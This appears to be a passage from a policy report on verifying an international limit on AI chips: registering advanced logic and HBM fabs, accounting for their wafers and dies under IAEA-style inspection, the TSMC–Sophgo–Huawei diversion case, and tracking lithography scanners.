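The host governments are unlikely to all sign at once. The table above is enough to work out how many plants the register would cover as they joined one by one, and the OECD figures of September 2025 allow a rough calculation of how much capacity it would cover.

Multiplying 48 fabs by an average of 72,000 wafers a month, in 8-inch equivalents, gives a world total of 3.46 million. Taiwan has 1.55 million, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. The OECD's text gives no figure for South Korea, but Kotasthane reads 0.39 million off the OECD chart. That leaves about 0.29 million for all other hosts, mainly Ireland and Israel.

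| Host that joins | Fabs added | Share of fabs covered | Share of capacity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 7 | 27% | 45% |
| South Korea | 4 | 42% | 56% |
| United States | 10 | 81% | 80% |
| Ireland | 2 | 88% | No separate figure |
| Israel | 1 | 92% | No separate figure |
| Japan | 0 so far | 92% | About 89% |
| China | At least 2 | 100% | 100% |

If only Taiwan took part, the register would cover less than half of the capacity but most of the world's AI chips. The World Trade Organization (WTO) credits TSMC with well over 85 percent of the most advanced chips made in 2022, and TSMC still makes the great majority of AI processors. Much of the other capacity goes to phones and personal computers. The register would miss TSMC's plants in Phoenix and Nanjing, and everything that Samsung, Intel and the smaller firms own elsewhere. Taiwan's unsettled legal status would also make it the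 hardest host to bring into a treaty in the ordinary way.

South Korea adds only 11 percent of capacity, but it matters more than that because Samsung is the obvious alternative for customers who want the newest processes but would rather avoid a monitored TSMC plant.

The United States adds more fabs than any other host. Seven of its ten belong to Intel, which mainly makes processors for personal computers and servers. The most important US fab for AI is TSMC's plant in Phoenix, whose capacity is growing by 1.8 times this year, according to Tom's Hardware. A register covering these three hosts would include about four-fifths of both plants and capacity.

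Ireland would add only two fabs, but one is Intel's main European plant with EUV machines. Once Ireland joined, the register would cover every commercial logic fab that uses EUV. Israel's single fab uses DUV and makes processors that Intel sells as its 7 nm class. Japan adds no certain entries today, but leaving it out would be odd because Rapidus is already making prototypes there and one of the world's three main HBM producers runs a fab in Hiroshima.

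That leaves China with about 11 percent, though the true figure may be higher because the data has gaps. If China had twice the capacity that the OECD estimates, the register would still cover about 80 percent of the world total without China. TSMC owns one of the two fabs in China in the count, but even if it were willing to admit inspectors there, it would need Beijing's consent.

These percentages are approximate. The OECD left research and pilot lines out of its count of 48 fabs but may have included them in the national totals, in which case the share left for Ireland, Israel and Japan is too small. The capacity figures are also a year older than the list of plants. Firms had another 1.6 million wafers of monthly capacity planned or under construction in the six fastest-expanding economies, including 0.62 million in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan. If they complete all of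 it, Taiwan's share of the world total will fall to around 40 percent and the American share will rise to about 29 percent.

An agreement that covered 89 percent of capacity would stop fewer than 89 percent of violations, because a buyer who wanted untracked chips would go to the plants that make up the other 11 percent. The risk from those plants depends on how many AI chips they could make if somebody tried. Their capacity is 0.39 million 8-inch equivalents a month, or about 170,000 12-inch wafers. Nobody could switch all of it to AI chips, but a small part would be enough to break a strict limit.

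### Smaller producers outside China

Neither GlobalFoundries nor UMC uses the newest processes. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm project in 2018 and makes 12 nm chips in Malta, New York. UMC can make 14 nm chips in Tainan but sells hardly any. The Tainan plant still qualifies for the register, which should record what a plant can make. Otherwise an owner could leave an idle 14 nm line unregistered and start it later.

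UMC is also developing a 12 nm process with Intel, which plans to run it in its own fabs in Chandler from 2027. The register would then include Intel fabs that use UMC's recipes to make chips for UMC's customers. Inspectors would deal with Intel for access and might need UMC's records to find out whose chips are on the wafers.

Rapidus, which the Japanese government set up with a group of Japanese firms and large subsidies from the state, is the only newcomer outside China attempting to make 2 nm chips. It made its first working 2 nm transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. Monitoring would be comparatively easy to arrange there, since inspectors could record the machines and agree on measuring points before the plant fills with customers' wafers.

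India has no fabs in scope. Its state laboratory in Mohali makes chips at 180 nm. Tata Electronics and the Taiwanese firm PSMC are building a plant in Dholera designed for about 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and older nodes. The other wafer fab that India approved in 2025, SicSem's in Odisha, is for silicon-carbide chips, which control electric power. If the members later extended coverage to 28 nm, Dholera would make India a host government.

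Russia has no fabs in scope either. Its largest chipmaker, Mikron, uses processes of about 90 nm and older. The government has set targets for much finer processes, but reaching them would require foreign machines that sanctions stop the main suppliers from selling to Russia. Both countries could therefore join as members with nothing to declare, and they would still have to report a new plant.

Research lines are easier to overlook. The research centre imec in Leuven, Belgium, and the Albany NanoTech complex in New York both have EUV machines, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that one aim of the European Union's new pilot lines is to reach 2 nm. Such lines process few wafers, but the strictest proposed limit would forbid a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would take roughly 400 H100s running at 30 percent of peak speed for 100 days. The dies for that many H100s fit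 on about seven wafers. A research line would struggle to produce a large, complex chip with a decent yield, and somebody would still have to obtain the memory and package the chips. But an agreement with a limit that low should list research lines and at least require them to report their wafers.

### The makers of high-bandwidth memory

HBM plants belong in a separate part of the register.

| Firm | Main plants for HBM | Host governments |
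|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Icheon and Cheongju | South Korea |
| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek | South Korea |
| Micron | Hiroshima and Taichung; new fabs in Idaho under construction | Japan, Taiwan, United States |
| CXMT and YMTC | Hefei and Wuhan, both at an early stage with HBM | China |

All of these governments except Japan's already host advanced logic fabs, so covering HBM would add few negotiations. But it could add a lot of inspection work if the register listed whole DRAM fabs instead of only the lines that make and stack HBM dies. The OECD counts 79 fabs that can make DRAM or NAND, more than its total for advanced logic. South Korea alone has capacity for 4.58 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers of such memory a month.

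SK Hynix runs large DRAM fabs in Wuxi, China, but makes its HBM in South Korea. A register that recorded only "DRAM" for each plant would not distinguish Wuxi from Icheon, in South Korea. The owner would therefore need to declare which plants supply dies for HBM and update the entry if that changed.

### What the firms could supply, and why they might refuse

A monitoring body would want three kinds of record from each firm. Capacity records show how many wafers each phase can start on each process. Customer records show who ordered the wafers and where the dies went. Tool records list the machines in the plant and show how many wafers passed through them. Every advanced chipmaker already keeps these records, because it could not run a fab or bill its customers without them.

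TSMC could probably supply the most useful records. According to Tom's Hardware, it runs its large sites through a central system that holds the same recipes, machine settings and measurements for all of them. It also analyses the machines' logs automatically. TSMC reports that its wafer shipments for AI accelerators will have grown elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, so it must already sort its wafers by use to some extent. The central system also makes it easier to move orders between plants, so inspectors would have to reconcile the company's total as well as each site's figures.

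TSMC would object on grounds of secrecy. It makes chips for Apple, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Some of these companies compete with each other, and all of them expect TSMC to protect their plans. Samsung and Intel could also use TSMC's yield figures to work out how far ahead it is. TSMC guards even minor details. For example, it announced that it now transfers a new process between fabs 20 percent faster than before, but did not disclose how long the transfer takes.

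Samsung makes both logic and HBM, so one agreement with the company would cover two parts of an AI chip. Because Samsung also designs its own processors and sells phones, its foundry customers may worry about who inside the company sees data gathered for inspectors. The conflicting database entries suggest that Samsung has disclosed little about which plant runs which process.

Intel's customer records would be short, because only $307 million of its manufacturing division's $17.8 billion in 2025 revenue came from outside customers, mainly for packaging. Inspections would be harder. The US government took a 10 percent stake in Intel in 2025, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and Intel has a contract to make chips for the American military. The government would therefore be host, part-owner and customer, and each role would give it reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from some wafers.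 GlobalFoundries also supplies American defence programmes and would raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

SMIC has the strongest reason to refuse. American export controls restrict what it can buy, so a list of its machines and spare parts would show Washington which suppliers still serve it and where further restrictions would do the most damage. A promise of confidentiality would not reassure SMIC much if the United States were a member of the body that held the list.

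## Inspecting a declared fab and accounting for its output

The register shows only that someone has declared a plant. Inspectors still have to check that the owner described it correctly and account for every wafer that enters it. Nuclear inspectors have done comparable work for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews their methods and sketches how governments could apply them to AI chips. Baker offers the sketch as evidence that known methods could work and says explicitly that it is not a policy proposal.

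An owner could cheat at a declared fab by making more wafers than it reported or by installing undeclared machines. Chips could also disappear on the way to the buyer. The table lists measures against all three, roughly in the order inspectors would use them. Most come from Baker, but the cameras come from the version of fab inspection that Scher and Thiergart describe.

| Step | What happens | What it detects |
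|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The owner files floor plans, a list of machines and the stock of wafers | Little by itself, but later visits can contradict a false entry |
| Baseline visit | Inspectors compare the building and machines with the declaration | Hidden rooms and undeclared machines |
| Wafer reports | The owner reports wafers started, shipped and scrapped | Output that does not fit the purchases of blank wafers and other materials |
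| Counters and cameras | Instruments record the wafers that pass through key machines | Unreported production between visits |
| Gate monitoring | Inspectors examine what enters and leaves the site | Undeclared wafers going out, undeclared machines or parts coming in |
| Unannounced visits | Inspectors arrive at random times | Anything the owner would tidy away before a scheduled visit |
| Chip sampling | Inspectors ask to see randomly chosen chips | Missing chips and chips that somebody has altered |

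### From the declaration to the spot check

Parts of a declaration may be false, but Baker argues that self-reporting still helps because a liar has to commit to details that somebody can check later. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. A fab's figures would also have to be consistent with each other. A given output of wafers requires certain amounts of machinery, blank wafers and power, so a cheating owner would have to falsify all these figures in proportion.

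On the baseline visit, inspectors walk through the building with the plans, measure rooms and check each machine against the list. At nuclear plants, the IAEA sometimes brings equipment that can detect alterations to a room or spaces underground, and it visits both during and after construction. Most advanced fabs are already finished, so inspectors could watch construction only at the new ones. They would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because chip-making machines need vacuum pumps, gas lines and drains, and inspectors can follow the pipes to look for undeclared machines. On the same visit, inspectors have to establish how many wafers are in the plant. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes three months to process each one holds about 60,000 at any time, in about 2,400 closed carriers of 25 wafers each.

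A fab's regular reports could follow an IAEA practice that Baker describes, the "mailbox declaration". The operator of a nuclear plant declares certain materials when they arrive and must hold them for a set time, during which inspectors may come at short notice to check them against the declaration. A fab could similarly report each outgoing batch and then hold it for a day, so the owner would have to commit to a number before knowing whether inspectors would come to check it.

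Instruments can monitor production between visits. Baker suggests fitting them to the machines or to their power supply. Lithography machines are an obvious choice because every wafer returns to them dozens of times, so inspectors can estimate output by counting exposures. If each wafer needs 70 exposures, 20,000 wafers need 1.4 million, and 1,000 undeclared wafers would add 70,000. The estimate is not exact because fabs repeat exposures that come out badly. If a fab repeats two percent, its owner could pass off the exposures for 400 extra wafers as repeats. A device that reads the code marked on each wafer would give a better count, and a camera beside it could show whether anyone was carrying wafers around the device.

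Gate monitoring was used at three missile assembly plants, where the United States and the Soviet Union stationed teams of 30 monitors outside each other's fences. The monitors stayed out of the buildings and examined anything large enough to hold a banned missile at a few designated exits, with an X-ray scanner if necessary. Wafers are much easier to smuggle than missiles. A carrier of 25 fits in the boot of a car, and a single die fits in a shirt pocket. The monitoring body could forbid owners to cut up wafers on the site, so that the smallest useful thing to steal would be a fragile disc 30 centimetres across. According to Baker, a later missile treaty left out gate monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. At a fab, gate monitoring would be more useful for checking machines coming in than as the only guard against wafers going out.

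The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of an inspection, but in states that have accepted its stronger rules it can give two hours or less. Nobody can dismantle and remove a lithography machine in a day, but moving a few wafer carriers takes minutes. Inspectors who come to count wafers therefore need to give the shorter notice and post a colleague at each exit. If an owner shipped unreported wafers on one day in ten, 22 random visits over a year would have a 90 percent chance of falling on at least one of those days.

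Inspectors also need to check chips that have left the factory. They draw serial numbers at random from the chip directory, ask the holders to produce those chips and look for signs of tampering. Baker derives the number of chips to examine in each round from this formula:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the detection probability the body wants, N is the number of chips in the directory, and M is the number that are missing or altered. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting that one percent of the chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 230, whether the directory lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If one chip in a thousand is missing, they need to check about 2,300.

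### A balance sheet for an illustrative plant

Consider an imaginary fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, all carrying dies of 814 mm², the size of the H100's. A common formula estimates how many dies fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The wafer's diameter d is 300 mm and S is the area of one die. Dividing the wafer's area by S gives 86.8. The formula then subtracts 23.4 for the incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves about 63 whole dies. Inspectors can count the die sites on an actual wafer, but the formula lets them test a declaration before they arrive.

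With 63 dies on each wafer, the plant starts 1.26 million die sites a month. If the owner reports a yield of 60 percent when the true yield is 61 percent, about 12,600 working dies go unrecorded each month. A 100-day run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes roughly 400 H100s, so one month's unrecorded dies would be enough for about thirty such runs. To collect enough for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the owner would have to underreport the yield in this way for more than two and a half years.

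Outsiders would struggle to verify a fab's yield to within one percentage point, because yield varies from batch to batch and rises as engineers improve the process. If inspectors could verify it only to within ten points, the owner could hide 126,000 dies a month.

They can avoid the problem by accounting for every site, whether or not the die on it works. Each site has to end up either as a die that a packaging plant has received or as scrap that inspectors have seen destroyed. The table shows this accounting for one month's wafers, assuming that the fab discards 500 of them during processing and that 60 percent of the dies on the rest work.

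| What became of the sites | Number | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| On 500 wafers discarded in the fab | 31,500 | Read the wafer codes and watch the wafers being crushed |
| Working dies sent for packaging | 737,100 | Compare with the packaging plant's receipts |
| Failed dies | 491,400 | Weigh them, examine a sample and watch their destruction |
| Total | 1,260,000 | Compare with 20,000 wafers at 63 sites each |

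One month's starts will never match the same month's shipments because each wafer spends so long in the plant, so the accounts have to follow each wafer by its code and count those still in the plant as stock. Test wafers, which fabs use to check that their machines are working properly, also need codes, because otherwise an owner could print real circuits on wafers recorded as tests.

Failed dies need the closest attention because many of them are still useful. A die counts as failed if the designer cannot sell it, even if much of it works. Nvidia's H100 has 144 processing blocks, but the main version runs with only 132 switched on so that the company can use dies with a few defects. A die with only 100 good blocks might be scrapped, yet somebody could still use it to train a model.

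If inspectors lost track of one percent of the failed dies, about 4,900 a month could leave unnoticed. Weighing is a cheap way to reduce that number. A die of this size weighs about 1.5 grams if the wafer has its full thickness, so the month's failed dies should weigh about 720 kilograms. A scale accurate to 0.1 percent would leave room for about 490 missing dies. (Packaging plants often grind wafers thinner before cutting them, in which case inspectors need to know the new thickness.)

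An owner could make up the missing weight by putting plain silicon in the bin. Inspectors would therefore also examine dies chosen at random, much as IAEA inspectors combine rough measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few. If one die in a thousand were fake, a sample of 2,300 would give a 90 percent chance of finding a fake, by Baker's formula. An owner who cheated at that rate every month would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing three monthly samples in a row.

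Good accounting could thus reduce the monthly loss that inspectors might miss from at least 12,600 dies to about 500. But 500 dies are enough for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so an agreement with a limit that strict cannot rely on the fab's accounts alone.

### Trade secrets and stopped production

Chipmakers would object that inspectors might learn their manufacturing methods. Machine settings and the sequence of steps would be very valuable to a competitor, and some inspectors would come from countries with competing firms. Even the balance sheet would reveal the yield, because anyone who knows how many dies were sent to packaging and how many were crushed can calculate it.

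Baker points out that inspectors verify nuclear agreements without seeing much of the research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers, but considers it unclear whether AI agreements can protect companies' secrets equally well. The host escorts nuclear inspectors, controls their travel, checks their equipment and provides some of it, but the inspectors can test the equipment with calibration standards to make sure nobody has sabotaged it. In a fab, escorts could keep inspectors to agreed routes and cover the screens that display machine settings.

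Sealed instruments would reduce the need for inspectors to enter the fab. A wafer counter in a tamper-evident box could be built to report only the number of wafers. The owner would want to be sure that the box recorded nothing else, and the inspectors that the owner had not altered it. Both sides could watch several identical boxes being made, pick one at random to install and take another apart. This would let them trust the hardware, although they would first have to agree on a design.

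The most cautious owners might keep inspectors out of the clean room. Inspectors could instead stay at the gate, as the missile monitors did, and count blank wafers going in and finished or scrapped wafers coming out. They would learn nothing about the recipe, or about the yield, since the wafers leave whole. They also would not know how many wafers were inside, but this is a limited problem because hidden wafers cannot be used to train a model until someone takes them out, cuts them up and packages them.

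Gate inspectors could even check roughly what is on a wafer, because the grid of dies is visible to the naked eye. A wafer has room for 63 H100-size dies or about 640 phone chips of 100 mm². The grid reveals only the size of the die, which any customer can measure on the finished product. A designer could evade this check by splitting an AI processor into many small dies and joining them later, so the check works only if inspectors also watch advanced packaging.

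The yield is harder to keep secret, since someone has to count the failed dies. The monitoring body could mix scrap from several products before weighing it, and could tell member governments only whether the balance closed. A few of its staff would still learn more than TSMC wants to share. The IAEA has a similar problem at uranium enrichment plants, where it makes short-notice inspections around centrifuges whose design is commercially sensitive and useful for making weapons.

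Inspectors would seriously disrupt production if they copied nuclear practice too closely. A full inventory at a large nuclear site can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks, and plants tend to shut down for it. A ten-day shutdown would lose the illustrative fab about 6,700 wafers, or 420,000 die sites, and no chipmaker would accept that loss every year.

Baker's estimate of inspection costs rests on the assumption that inspectors can check a fab's output without stopping the fab, for instance by monitoring what enters and leaves the machines. Baker warns that the costs could otherwise be much higher. The assumption is reasonable for wafers, because an advanced fab already tracks every carrier by computer. Inspectors could ask for a few dozen random carriers, read the codes on the wafers inside and send them on their way. Some process steps have to follow one another within hours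 and a delay can ruin the wafers, so inspectors would have to pick their carriers at points where wafers normally wait.

Weekly inspections of all 26 fabs counted above would require about 1,350 visits a year, which is a manageable number. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, and its 2022 verification budget was about $150 million. Permanent teams of 30 at each of the 16 sites would be a heavier commitment, requiring 480 people.

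### Could inspections start within a year?

Scher and Thiergart rate inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as highly feasible, and think the measures would take less than a year to design and implement. The measures include cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. Inspectors would check the plant's capacity, look for unauthorised production or distribution, and confirm that new chips have any security features the agreement requires.

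In their scheme, a "high" rating means that they know of no major technological hurdle. The rating does not measure whether governments would agree, because they assume that governments would. They assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that thousands of people could easily be found if a measure required them. They describe these assumptions as "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their ratings, which they made quickly.

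One year seems too short even compared with their other estimates. They allow up to two years for gate monitoring at data centres, which are simpler buildings with far fewer deliveries of chemicals, gases and spare parts. At a fab, the last of the wafers counted at the baseline visit would leave the plant about three months later, and inspectors could not complete their first full balance until then. Hiring people who understand chip manufacturing but do not work for a competitor would also take time.

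International inspectors do not appear to have tried to reconcile the output of a working advanced fab. American officials check how some Chinese firms use controlled goods, but that is a much smaller task. Without a trial, nobody outside the industry knows how many wafers a well-run fab normally fails to account for because of breakage, unreadable codes and clerical mistakes. If it is one in ten thousand, inspectors can investigate every case. If it is one in a hundred, a diversion of 200 wafers a month from the illustrative plant, carrying 12,600 dies, would look like ordinary losses.

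A cooperative owner could find this out without a treaty by letting an outside auditor track the wafers in one phase of one plant for six months. Under an agreement, declarations, baseline visits and wafer reports could plausibly begin in the first year. Sealed counters would probably come later, because the two sides would have to agree on their design and test them on machines in commercial production.

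### Following the wafers to packaging

Accounting for the wafers has to continue at the plant that cuts and packages them, through a chain of custody like the one Shavit proposed. The fab seals a carrier, reports the number on the seal and the codes of the wafers inside, and names the recipient. When the carrier arrives, the packaging plant reports the seal number and wafer codes it received. If the reports differ, or the plant's report is late, inspectors know who had the wafers last. Baker would add video cameras, GPS devices and security for the vehicles.

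The unit being tracked changes twice. When the packaging plant cuts up a wafer, it closes one wafer record and opens 63 die records. When it joins a die to its memory, it closes the die record and opens one for the package. Some pieces break at both steps, so a dishonest plant could claim more breakage than it had. As with failed dies, the remedy is to require that broken pieces go to a place where inspectors can count and destroy them. For chips that owners retire, Baker mentions the slower alternative of storing them until they are obsolete. That might also suit companies that would rather keep their failed dies under seal than let outsiders examine them.

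Many chips can store a permanent electronic code that identifies the wafer they came from and their position on it. If the agreement required such codes, inspectors could read the code on a finished chip anywhere in the world and trace the chip to its position on a particular wafer. If the fab's owner had reported that chip as scrap, finding it in working order would be clear evidence of diversion. However, the codes would have to resist forgery by a state, and Scher and Thiergart note that basic serial numbers do not.

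A holder might also answer every request for a particular chip by claiming to have just shipped it. To prevent this, Baker suggests that data centres and storage sites keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. Packaging plants could follow the same rule, which would slightly delay every delivery.

Tracking every wafer this closely would be wasteful. Based on the OECD figures, the world's advanced fabs can start about 1.5 million 12-inch wafers a month, and a large share of these carry chips for phones and personal computers. The full chain of custody could apply to wafers with large dies, or with dies meant for packages that contain HBM. For the others, the fab might only need to report the customer and the number of wafers, with occasional checks that the dies match the fab's description.

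### Using memory records as a cross-check

Every AI chip with HBM contains parts recorded in at least two separate accounts, which inspectors can compare. An H100 needs one logic die and five working HBM stacks, so the 737,100 working dies in the illustrative balance would need about 3.69 million stacks. If the owner secretly packaged another 12,600 dies, it would need 63,000 more stacks, about 1.7 percent of the declared number. Somebody would have to obtain those stacks without the memory makers reporting them.

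The ratio differs between products. Nvidia's B200, for example, combines two logic dies with eight stacks. The monitoring body would need a parts list for each type of package and an allowance for breakage. It would also have to check the HBM makers by the same site-by-site method. They too have failed dies and stacks, and a loose estimate of their yield could easily hide 1.7 percent.

Packaging records are a limited check on TSMC, because it packages most of its AI chips itself and could falsify the fab's records and the packaging plant's together. HBM sales records from SK Hynix and Micron are more valuable as independent evidence, since these companies run no advanced logic fabs and would have to join in the deception. Samsung makes both logic chips and HBM, so a package made entirely by Samsung would lack this safeguard. For those packages, inspectors could check the sales records for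 another part, such as the substrate, the small circuit board under the package, which every package needs and specialised firms supply.

Memory records would miss memory bought before monitoring started and chips designed to work without HBM. They also cannot show who really owns the finished chip.

### When the fab is known and the customer is not

In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor made by the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die from TSMC (Claims Journal, 2025). American export rules prohibited TSMC from supplying Huawei, and TSMC said it had delivered nothing to Huawei after September 2020.

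The dies apparently came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that two unnamed people said Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which placed the order with TSMC. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Sophgo denied any involvement and said it had given TSMC evidence of this. No court has tested the two people's account, but it is supported by reports that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor.

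TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of these chips (TelecomLead, *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*). If the dies were about as large as the H100's, they would have filled some 48,000 wafers, more than two months' output of the illustrative plant. An owner who hid one percentage point of that plant's yield would need almost twenty years to divert that many chips.

A wafer balance would not have caught this, because the false entry was the customer. TSMC was a known manufacturer, nobody stole any wafers, and every die could have gone to the customer named on the order.

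TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 the US government blacklisted Sophgo, as Verdict notes. By April, The Japan Times (2025) was reporting, again citing two unnamed people, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. Fines can reach twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty that large would imply sales of at least $500 million.

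The Commerce Department had evidently imposed no such fine by February 2026. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) called the settlement with the chip-equipment maker the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history. The bureau had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023.

Cutting off Sophgo did not recover the dies already delivered. *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (Bloomberg Government, October 2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix and an older type of HBM. Huawei, or somebody acting for it, had therefore collected memory as well as logic dies. A monitoring body that compared sales records for the memory and the dies might have asked why the buyers did not match.

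The United States has responded by vetting the companies that design chips. Since January 2025, fabs have had to presume that advanced logic chips are restricted, but a packaging firm could still clear a chip by confirming its transistor count. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route for designers based in or owned from China and certain other countries, unless it has approved or authorised them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), fabs and packaging firms now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Israeli designers are among those who cannot become "authorised" and would need individual approval.

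Vetting on this scale disrupts legitimate business. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused several shipments while it checked whether the chips' designers complied with the rule. Some of the designers were not Chinese, and a source complained that the rule also covers processors for phones and cars. TSMC has not confirmed the pause, but trend's *TSMC setzt Aufträge für China-Chips aus* reports that the company said it would comply with the rule where it applies.

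An international body could rely less on vetting chip designers in advance if it required every buyer of AI chips to declare where the chips are. Sophgo would then have had to give locations for nearly 3 million chips and show inspectors any they selected. If most of the dies were already inside Huawei's processors, a sample of ten or twenty would almost certainly have exposed Sophgo as a false customer.

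## Tracking chip-making machines

Wafer accounts and customer checks work only at declared fabs. A monitoring body can also count fabs by tracking the machines they need, because the toolmakers own no fabs and keep their own sales records. For example, if ASML's records showed that it had installed ten scanners (the lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers) at a site missing from the list of declared fabs, inspectors would know to visit that site.

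### The toolmakers and their governments

| Step | Main suppliers | Supplier states |
|---|---|---|
| Printing patterns with EUV | ASML | Netherlands |
| Printing patterns with immersion DUV (water between lens and wafer) | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Printing coarser patterns with dry DUV | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Coating wafers with light-sensitive resist and developing it | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
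| Depositing thin layers of material | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
| Etching material away | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Measuring and inspecting wafers | KLA, Applied Materials | United States |

Immersion scanners are the best machines to count because every advanced fab has them and almost all come from one company, ASML. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts ASML's share of the immersion market at 98.7 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. Nikon sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, so a register of new scanners would grow by fewer than 150 entries a year.

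A scanner is also useless without a coater track, the machine beside it that spreads the resist, bakes it and develops the pattern. Fabs buy the two together because they have to match mechanically and thermally. Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the track market in 2022, and most resist is Japanese too. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023 by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that Japan could halt chipmaking in any country by withholding resist.

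Suppliers keep servicing their machines after selling them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* notes that ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025 from servicing and upgrading machines its customers already owned. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields at Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their machines. An owner who wants a scanner to keep working therefore has a strong reason to let the maker's engineers visit, and each visit confirms where the machine is.

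### What a machine register would record

The register would give each machine one entry, which opens when the toolmaker ships it and closes when somebody destroys it.

| Record | Who has it now | What new law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and model | Toolmaker | A duty to report every sale to the monitoring body |
| Site | Toolmaker, and the export authority if it issued a licence | The exact building, and any link to a neighbouring fab |
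| Transfer to another site or owner | Both owners; the toolmaker if it moves or services the machine | Notice before the move |
| Service visits and spare parts | Toolmaker | Permission to share confidential customer records |
| Number of exposures | Owner, in the machine's logs | A right for inspectors to read the count |
| Retirement | Owner | Proof that the lens and light source no longer work |

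Toolmakers could supply the first two records quickly. In November 2023, the head of ASML's China business said the company had installed about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines there, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). Press counts are a poor substitute for toolmakers' records. Tom's Hardware corrected the headline of *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) after ASML explained that 600 was its yearly production target worldwide.

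Transfers and retirements would be harder to track, since an owner can sell a used machine without telling its maker. Scrapped machines matter too, because lenses, lasers and stages from a broken scanner could be used in another one.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of controls on equipment and materials as only "medium", meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice. It rates the detection of new fab construction as "high".

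The members would also have to choose which machines to register. A scanner's resolution, given as half the spacing between lines, follows from a standard equation:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens collects, and k₁ describes how close the fab's process comes to the physical minimum of 0.25. In quadruple patterning, a fab prints widely spaced lines, grows material along their sides, removes the original lines, then repeats the last two steps, leaving four lines for each one printed. TSMC's 7 nm process has wires 40 nm apart, so the scanner only needs to print lines 160 nm apart, a half-pitch of 80 nm.

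SemiAnalysis points out that a dry DUV scanner with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 0.93 could do this at a k₁ of 0.385, well above the minimum. For the 64 nm spacing of TSMC's 16 nm process, an even older type of scanner with a wavelength of 248 nm would be enough. SemiAnalysis estimates that doubling the cost of lithography at 14 nm would raise the cost of a wafer by only about 19 percent.

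These calculations cover only what the optics allow. The scanner also has to align each layer closely with the one below, and SemiAnalysis does not say how accurate that alignment must be. Still, a register with a 16/14 nm cut-off should include the better dry scanners and record at least their site and owner, because a state could otherwise equip an undeclared line with untracked machines.

### How many scanners a fab needs

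Once inspectors know how many scanners a fab has, they can estimate the most wafers it could make:

scanners needed = (wafers a month × exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers an hour × hours in a month × uptime)

Take a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month on a 7 nm process without EUV. Tom's Hardware cites a published comparison which found that SMIC's version needs about 19 masks for multiple patterning, from the first layers up to the second layer of wiring. Each mask means one exposure. The count leaves out the upper wiring and the simpler layers, so it is a minimum. ASML's best immersion scanner exposes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A month has 730 hours. If the machine runs 80 percent of the time, which is an assumption, the sum is:

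(20,000 × 19) ÷ (330 × 730 × 0.8) = 380,000 ÷ 192,720 ≈ 2

Two scanners is certainly too few in practice, because most scanners in Chinese fabs are older than ASML's flagship and no fab runs a scanner at its rated speed all month. If we assume 40 immersion exposures per wafer, 200 wafers an hour and 75 percent uptime, the fab would need eight scanners.

These results can be checked against a 2023 SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's hundred or more DUV scanners could support well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, or roughly 1,000 per scanner. At that rate, the fab would need about twenty scanners, although the estimate also counts dry scanners, which print the coarser layers.

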